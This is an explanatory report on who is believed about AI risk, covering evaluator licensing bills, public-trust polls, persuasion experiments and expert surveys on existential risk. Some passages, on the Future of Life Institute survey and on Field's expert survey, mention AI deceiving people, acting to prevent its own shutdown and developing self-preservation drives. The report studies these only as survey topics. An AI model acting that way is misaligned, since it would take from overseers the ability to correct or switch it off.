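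An Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has written the safety plan the act requires and followed it. The plan has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it prevents model theft. The company sets its own thresholds, so a careful auditor could truthfully certify a company that had fully followed a weak plan.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the state would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Trade groups usually oppose new duties for their members, but some people who want more outside scrutiny, such as Cotra of METR, share this worry. She and TechNet differ on the remedy, since a lack of standards can be a reason to postpone audits or to publish more of what auditors see.

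### The dispute over licensing evaluators

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed addressing the neighbour problem with a licence. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit, and it describes the auditor's competence in almost the same words as the Illinois law. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the previous three years would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization".

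To get the licence, an organisation would send the Commerce Department a plan setting out its tests, its methods and the technical qualifications of its staff. The department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. The organisation would then report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and a senior member of its staff would certify that it was qualified and free of conflicts.

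The official could also revoke the licence, for example if the evaluator's methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. In the second case, the evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. Few other experts on AI risk face any formal penalty for being wrong, and a newspaper can keep quoting a commentator whose predictions have failed for ten years.

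Anthropic had been showing legislators a different proposal, a confidential draft bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, could take payment from the companies they evaluate as long as it did not depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

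Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. Those agencies had government recognition, so licensing auditors would not remove the incentive by itself, and would help only if officials were willing to revoke licences. Bullock's argument also applies partly to Illinois, where companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody issues licences, though the state's rules on competence and financial interests would make the worst choices harder to defend.

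Critics of Anthropic's approach mostly overlook an argument in its favour. Whoever licenses the evaluators decides whose expertise counts, so a hostile administration could refuse licences to honest critics or give them to loyal amateurs. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted, which would explain why the company trusted officials so little. Self-certification is still a poor defence against political interference, because it lets in the loyal amateurs too. Congress could instead write minimum qualifications into the law and let rejected applicants appeal to a court.

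Anthropic's draft would also have given evaluators less influence after they had reported. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. A judge with no training in machine learning would then be in the position of Goldman's novice, choosing between the company's experts and the government's. Courts regularly do this in medical cases, but they can rely on professional standards in medicine that AI evaluation does not yet have.

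After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, but did not specifically promise to license evaluators. The *FRONTIER Act* would let panels of experts advise the government on which licences to grant and revoke, and leaves the Under Secretary to decide how to choose those experts.

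## Polls and experiments on which experts the public believes

Pollsters ask people whom they trust about AI. Experimenters can show everyone the same statement, change only the description of the speaker, and measure how much people's opinions change. There are many polls on trust and AI but almost no such experiments, so estimates of how much the speaker matters have to come from research on crime, climate change and medicine.

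### Whom people say they trust

Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that only 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders in a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey, less than for any other group Pew asked about. Pew's standard question is how much confidence people have in a group "to act in the best interests of the public". Pew Research Center (2026) put it to 5,111 adults for a report on trust in science published in January 2026, and found that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, including 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans.

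Pew's question is about motives more than knowledge. Someone could think Sam Altman understands AI very well and still doubt that he puts the public first.

People who trust scientists in general may also trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how a panel of American adults rated scientists from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, just under the midpoint, while scientists in general scored 3.56. The gap was less than half as wide for competence, where AI scientists scored 3.65 and scientists in general 3.91. Respondents also doubted that AI scientists shared their values, and AI scientists' lowest score was for avoiding unintended consequences. So the public mostly accepts that AI scientists know their subject but is less sure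 about their intentions.

Respondents could have taken "AI scientists" to mean professors at Berkeley or engineers at OpenAI, and the ratings don't show which. They do suggest that the subject is not yet very partisan. On the overall scale, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points in their ratings of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023.

A Future of Life Institute survey came closer to asking whom people believe about AI risk, though the institute is a campaigning body and its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the survey, which polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. When asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, 69% included AI researchers at universities or nonprofits, or international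 bodies. Companies and their leaders scored much lower. The 69% combines several answers, so it is not the share who trust university scientists.

In the full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents trusted university researchers most, followed by international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The report presents these answers last, after long descriptions of superhuman AI and its dangers. If the interviews followed the same order, respondents had just spent several minutes considering what AI companies might do wrong before they were asked whether they trusted those companies.

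The institute also found that people who knew little about AI trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, while better-informed people did not. Part of that pattern may come from how the institute measured knowledge. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believes those things has a reason to distrust the companies, regardless of what else they know.

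Other polls ask whom people would trust with power, which is a different question from whose statements they believe. A voter can believe a chief executive's warning and, for that reason, want someone else to write the rules. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82% of American voters said in August 2023 that they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that Anthropic later surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions about the technology. Anthropic gained little by publishing that number, so it probably didn't design the survey to flatter itself.

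There is less evidence from outside the United States. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, reports that people in Southeast Asia were consistently the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. People in Singapore may therefore be more likely than people in Britain to believe a warning from a government institute.

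None of these figures covers former employees of AI companies or campaigners. Coxon's post reached more people than most newspapers do, but there seems to be no national poll on how much the public trusts people in his position.

### Worry about AI is a separate matter

After Coxon's resignation, several pollsters asked Americans how much they feared AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults that month. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 26% thought AI leaders gave such warnings as a marketing stunt.

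Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The numbers don't go that far. Somebody who has feared AI since watching *The Terminator* would count among the two thirds without having believed any executive. And if about 67% of adults see a moderate chance of destruction while only 33% have confidence in tech leaders, then at least 34% must fear AI and lack that confidence. (The two figures come from different surveys two months apart, so this is a rough minimum.)

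The Future of Life Institute's survey also suggests that worrying about AI doesn't lead people to look for an expert. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with about 20% of all respondents.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* and grouped them by how much authority they thought science should have. Among those who gave science the least authority, 53% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of those who gave it the most. But support for AI research rose from 50% in the first group to 75% in the second. Trust in science was much more strongly linked to what people wanted done about AI than to how dangerous they thought it was.

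### One warning, several speakers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests how much the speaker affects whether people believe a warning about AI. Researchers could write one paragraph warning that AI may escape human control and tell readers, at random, that it came from an engineer who had just resigned, a chief executive or a campaigner. Any reliable difference in belief between the groups would be due to the description of the speaker. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two speakers, the researchers would need about 1,600 readers for each, which an ordinary online survey could recruit.

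Most experiments on AI risk vary the message rather than who delivers it. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present problems such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about catastrophe and others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried respondents more to begin with.

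Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against a common complaint about AI safety campaigners, but only as it applies to individual readers. It doesn't show whether a legislature with limited time for AI would spend it all on extinction and neglect bias. It also doesn't show whether readers respond differently to different experts, because the groups read different claims. To test that, Hoes and Gilardi would have had to give everyone the same headline about catastrophe and attribute it to Hinton for some readers and to Altman for others.

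Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gave them a reason to find out what works but also some interest in a clear answer. They attribute existential risk's low ranking to people's reluctance to think about death and poor grasp of exponential growth. They tested neither explanation, and distrust of the speaker could also produce this result.

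*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction and was unusual, as the 50% starting point shows. No second audience heard the same talk from a different speaker, so the study can't show how much the choice of speaker mattered.

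The closest experiments that keep a text the same and vary its stated author are on subjects other than AI risk. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 1,600 Americans read arguments on policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the text, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about its origin. The arguments shifted opinion by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

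Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 people false news items with warning labels from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. Every kind of label reduced trust in the false items. The AI system's labels worked modestly better than the rest, mainly among people who distrusted news organisations.

The speaker can still matter on AI risk, because readers in the policy experiment had a whole argument to think about, whereas most people who saw Coxon's warning probably saw only a headline. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a difficult final examination. Students who thought it would affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. When the change was ten years away and would affect only others, they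 responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high school class. Loss of control over AI may seem just as remote to a busy reader, and a speaker's job title has the most influence when an issue seems remote.

Some people in the field suspect that women discount warnings about AI because men deliver most of them. Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Women might worry even more if more of the warnings came from women, but the suspicion has little support so far.

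### Speaking against one's own interest

In the classic experiment on self-interest, reported in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview with Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted criminal. In one version he argued that the courts should be more lenient, and in the other that they should be stricter. Other students read the same arguments from a respected public official.

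When Napolitano asked for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and opinions moved slightly the other way. When he asked for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. The students could see that he stood to lose from stricter courts, so they had less reason to suspect him of arguing for his own benefit. Goldman recommends discounting claims that serve the speaker's interests, and these ordinary readers did so without instruction.

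Later researchers found the same pattern with more ordinary speakers. In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found that a speech in favour of environmental protection was more persuasive when the speaker's background or audience had led people to expect him to side with business. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law created "death panels". A correction from a Republican, who might have been expected to spread the rumour, worked better than one from a Democrat or a neutral source. There seems to be no large modern repetition of the Napolitano study itself, and samples in 1966 were small by current standards.

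A visible sacrifice can also make an advocate more persuasive. Kraft-Todd and colleagues (*Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, 2018) studied volunteers who promoted solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had bought panels through the scheme recruited 63% more households than those who hadn't. Online experiments that varied only whether the volunteer had bought panels supported the finding, which suggests that the difference was not just due to more enthusiastic volunteers being better at the job.

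Persuasion is a problem when it replaces scrutiny. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, found that people who do not much enjoy thinking hard examined a message less carefully when its source seemed honest. If someone gave up a fortune to issue a warning, an audience may therefore accept claims for which it would have wanted evidence from a richer colleague. Experiments like these measure how far opinions move, and the students who agreed with Napolitano had learned nothing about whether stricter courts reduce crime. A fraud who understood the effect could also invent a sacrifice to seem honest.

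### Scientists who campaign

Many scientists fear that they will lose credibility if they advocate a policy. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from reporting a research finding to recommending a specific policy.

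His credibility stayed about equally high in five versions, including one where he asked for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't change significantly in any version. With about 200 readers per version, however, the experiment could easily have missed a drop smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, so it is better evidence against a large drop than against a small one.

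The nuclear result suggests that people react both to the fact that a scientist asks for something and to what he asks for. A 2018 experiment with a national sample, *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, found that just talking about a risk can make an audience guess a scientist's politics. Liberals, for example, revised their view of a scientist's politics most when he discussed the dangers of marijuana. These guesses sometimes affected how credible the scientist seemed.

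Party politics has a much larger effect. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, showed the endorsement to some of 4,260 Americans. Donald Trump's supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* far less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in general a little less. Biden's supporters hardly changed.

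AI researchers who campaign are probably closer to Kotcher's climate scientist than to *Nature*, since opinion on AI does not yet follow party lines closely. That could change quickly if one party made pausing AI development its policy. In the Politico poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's already wanted a pause. The two groups differed less on whether AI might destroy humanity.

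### What happens when speakers disclose a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can leave listeners worse off. Coxon disclosed his OpenAI shares, and METR discloses its ties to Anthropic.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of those cases, the estimator learned about the adviser's incentive.

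Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. They may have felt free to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or they may have been making up for the discount they expected estimators to apply. Estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but by less than the advisers had added. Their guesses rose from about $17 to $18, were less accurate and earned them less money. Because the jar held a known sum, the researchers could check whether people trusted their advisers too much, which nobody can do for a forecast of extinction.

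The same researchers got similar results in later experiments in 2011. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but also felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Most people who read about AI decide in private, so this pressure should matter more for a senator questioning a company chief in person.

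Disclosure also worked well in an experiment where advisers could refuse a conflict of interest (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014, *Nothing to Declare*). Those who would have to disclose the conflict usually refused it, and their advice improved. An AI evaluator that has to publish its ties may likewise decide not to take a company's money, which helps the public even if nobody reads the disclosure.

Some audiences discount industry-funded research too heavily. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. When a summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high as when it named the National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Readers who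 dismiss everything an AI company publishes about its models would make the same mistake, since some of the best evidence of dangerous behaviour comes from the companies' own tests.

### If an employee, a chief executive and a campaigner said the same thing

Suppose three people each say there is a real chance that companies will lose control of AI within five years. One has just resigned from a frontier AI company, another runs one, and the third leads a group that wants a ban. The experiments give some idea of how an audience might react to each, though nobody has run them with these speakers.

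The former employee has the same advantage Napolitano had, provided people know what the employee gave up to give the warning. A headline that reads only "Anthropic researcher quits" leaves out the forfeited shares. Readers may also imagine a different motive, such as a grudge or a book deal, and the effect depends on what they believe about the speaker's interests, whether or not they are right. The effect should also weaken with repetition, because Eagly's audiences gave extra credit to speakers who defied expectations, and after several resignations people come to expect insiders who leave to be alarmed.

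Public trust in a chief executive's warnings is harder to predict. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. A reader who thinks that fear is bad for business will conclude that he is speaking against his own interest, and may believe him more than a professor. Another reader, like the 26% in the Politico poll, will see the essay as an advertisement. Both readers consider his self-interest, but they make different guesses about how Anthropic makes money. The low general confidence in tech leaders suggests that many people start closer to the second reader, but Pew's question didn't measure how they would respond to a particular warning.

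People expect campaigners to make alarming statements, so those statements gain no credibility from being surprising. Kotcher's results are encouraging only for campaigners whom the public sees as scientists, such as Bengio, and even they might lose credibility by proposing something as divisive as nuclear power was in that experiment. There is no similar study of campaigners without scientific credentials. A journalist's choice of description could affect how much the public trusts them, since the same person can be called an "activist" or a "researcher at a nonprofit", and the second is close to one of the most trusted descriptions in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

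## Surveys of experts and the effect of who is counted as one

Researchers who survey experts need a list of people to invite, called a sampling frame. For a survey of doctors, they could use the medical register. AI has no such register, so each research team must first decide who counts as an expert.

### Whom the surveys invited

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys published researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference, and offered them $50 to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working email addresses. Asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely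 bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Those answers are now three years old. AI Impacts' 2024 edition is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) used a broader list. In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online archive that many researchers use before or instead of a journal. They first published results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire; the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

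For its 2025 report, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Some 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups nevertheless wanted more regulation.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited people who work on AI risk. They accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They sent invitations, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. The 272 experts included risk managers at large companies, professors, policymakers,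 and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. Because the experts had read one another's answers, their final opinions are weaker evidence than 272 independent ones would be.

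| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, run in 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | How likely is an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction? | Median of 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, run in 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 (4%) | What one thing worries you most? | 3% named existential risk |
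| Pew, run in 2024 | US authors and speakers at AI conferences | 1,013 | How will AI affect the United States over 20 years? | 56% expected a positive effect |
| Saeri and colleagues, run in 2025 | People with two years' work or three research contributions on AI risk | 272 (20% where the team could track it) | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030? | At least 10% for 18 risks |

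Jacob Coxon's three years at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have qualified him for the MIT panel, which accepted experience at an AI research laboratory. AI Impacts would have invited him only if he had published at one of the six venues it sampled, in the year its survey covered.

### How the question changes the answer

The surveys in the table differ in their questions as well as their lists, so the gaps between their results do not show how much the lists matter. Few researchers in the UCL survey named extinction as their top worry, and Karanam, a member of the UCL team, titled a piece on the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But most of those researchers may still think extinction is possible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name disinformation as the top worry because it is already happening.

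The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put 4% under "alignment and control", 2% under "advanced AI", 1.6% under "safety" and 1% under "disempowerment". Adding these to existential risk gives 12%. One answer could receive up to three labels, so the share of researchers with a worry of this kind is between 4% and 12%. The largest category, malicious use, accounted for 10.6% of answers.

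The two teams got similar answers when they asked about similar things. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of the UCL respondents chose misinformation from a list of possible harms. Most respondents in both surveys were also optimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. In the UCL survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks, and only 9% saw more risks.

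O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The AI Impacts results give this some support. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. People with technical training may be less easily swayed, but the 5% estimate is clearly a rough guess.

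Even a rough guess about extinction risk can be informative. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. Thousands of researchers give extinction a chance of about 5%, which shows that the claim was wrong even if the true risk is ten times higher or lower.

The MIT result sounds more alarming than the other three partly because its threshold is lower. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a wave of online fraud could count even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high estimates can pull up. In the AI Impacts survey, answers about extremely bad outcomes had a median of 5% and an average of 9%.

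Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team was neutral on the subject. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, paid for the AI Impacts survey. The UCL researchers study science and society, and they present their 3% figure as a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. Each team asked a question that suited its own view of the subject, which it could do without distorting any data.

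### How the list changes the answer

People qualified for the MIT panel by working on AI risk. Few sceptics choose to do that work, so the eligibility rule excluded many of them. Panel members rated only the risks on which they considered themselves expert, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own specialities, and that those who volunteered may be more worried than other experts.

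Lists based on publications leave out different people depending on which venues they cover. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who study biased algorithms often publish at those conferences, so including them would probably have increased concern about bias. The UCL list was broader but came from four technical sections of the archive, and only 4.5% of its respondents named bias as their main worry, including 8% of women and 4% of men. Women made up 18% of the sample, so a list with equal numbers of women and men would have produced a figure closer to 6%.

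Most respondents to both surveys also worked outside the companies that build the largest models. Grace and colleagues checked public records and found that the share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Readers can therefore learn little from either total about what the builders of frontier models think. AI Impacts found the same median of 5% in industry and academia, but its "industry" category includes many firms that have never trained a frontier model.

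The AI Impacts results would have been slightly less alarming if only veterans counted as experts. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48% of those with twenty or more. The survey cannot show which group is closer to the truth. Veterans may have learned from earlier predictions that failed, or they may be too attached to their field to think badly of it, as Bengio says he once was.

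### Who replies

Even a survey sent to a perfect list of experts can give a misleading result if some kinds of people are more likely to answer. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are highly concerned about AI risk. If 30% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the other 800 reply, the pollster receives 60 answers from the first group and 80 from the second. A pollster who treats those 140 answers as representative will report that 43% of the field is highly concerned, when the true figure is 20%.

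The response rate in this example is 14%, close to the rate AI Impacts achieved. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce random error but not this bias. If response patterns did not change, the result would still be 43%.

In general, if a share c of the field is concerned and concerned people are k times as likely to reply as others, their share of the respondents is

kc / (kc + 1 − c).

Pollsters see the share of respondents who hold a view, but they usually don't know the share among everyone invited or how much more likely people with that view were to reply. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with that view were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share among everyone invited was about 17%. If they were one and a half times as likely, it was about 29%, and if they were less likely to reply,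 it was more than 38%.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think that its k was not far from 1. It told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and the payment gave people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

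The best evidence in the *FAQ* comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about those impacts. They had no obvious cause to promote, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so campaigners answering in large numbers cannot explain the headline figure. Some bias is still possible, because some recipients may have recognised the organisers' names or followed the links to earlier surveys.

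Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation to the survey, suspected that junior people were more likely to respond because they get less email. She was partly right, since researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. But this hardly affected the result, because 59% of these highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

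The UCL team offered no payment and did not report a comparison between respondents and non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. The MIT team knows even less about who declined. It could follow up only 826 invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey, and its public form has no meaningful response rate because anybody could have filled it in.

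### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey meant to find out why experts disagree about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe ("P(doom)" in slang). Field did the work during a fellowship at ERA, a programme in Cambridge, England, that supports research on AI safety and funded the survey.

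Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had taken part in the ERA fellowship. A year of professional work in machine learning, or one peer-reviewed paper, was enough to qualify. About 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship.

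The most quoted result is that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's table has 77%). But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, since an aircraft engineer should be concerned about crashes even if passengers worry about them too much. The 78% therefore measures support for a professional duty and is weak evidence of how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

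Field put the same statements to every group, so the survey gives a cleaner test of how the definition of "expert" affects the answer. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. An industry-only panel would therefore lean towards agreeing, while a panel with equal numbers from industry and AI safety would average 2.57 and lean towards disagreeing. The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of only seven people, so their exact score deserves little weight.

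Field found that opinions formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a badly behaved system. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People in the first cluster tended to want human-level AI sooner than those in the second.

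Field identified these clusters of statements from the correlations between answers. They do not show that the experts themselves divide into two camps, because the answers would still be correlated if most respondents were in the middle and a few were at each end. The average answer on whether future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

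Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that an intelligent system will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal is. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's summary says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which is too low.) The people least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with these ideas, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

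Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23), and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. With around 100 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about −0.4. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, against 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew about it, so the 15% represents about four people.

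If the link is real, it may be because learning raises concern. Somebody who assumes that an off switch solves everything may reconsider after reading why a system with goals might resist being switched off. In a small experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the texts made a difference. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a very large effect. It is also weak evidence about the effect of years of study, because respondents read for only five minutes.

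Another explanation is that researchers read about AI safety because they are already worried, while those who find the subject silly have no reason to. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% on the questions specifically about extinction, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about a danger because it worries them. On the broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%.

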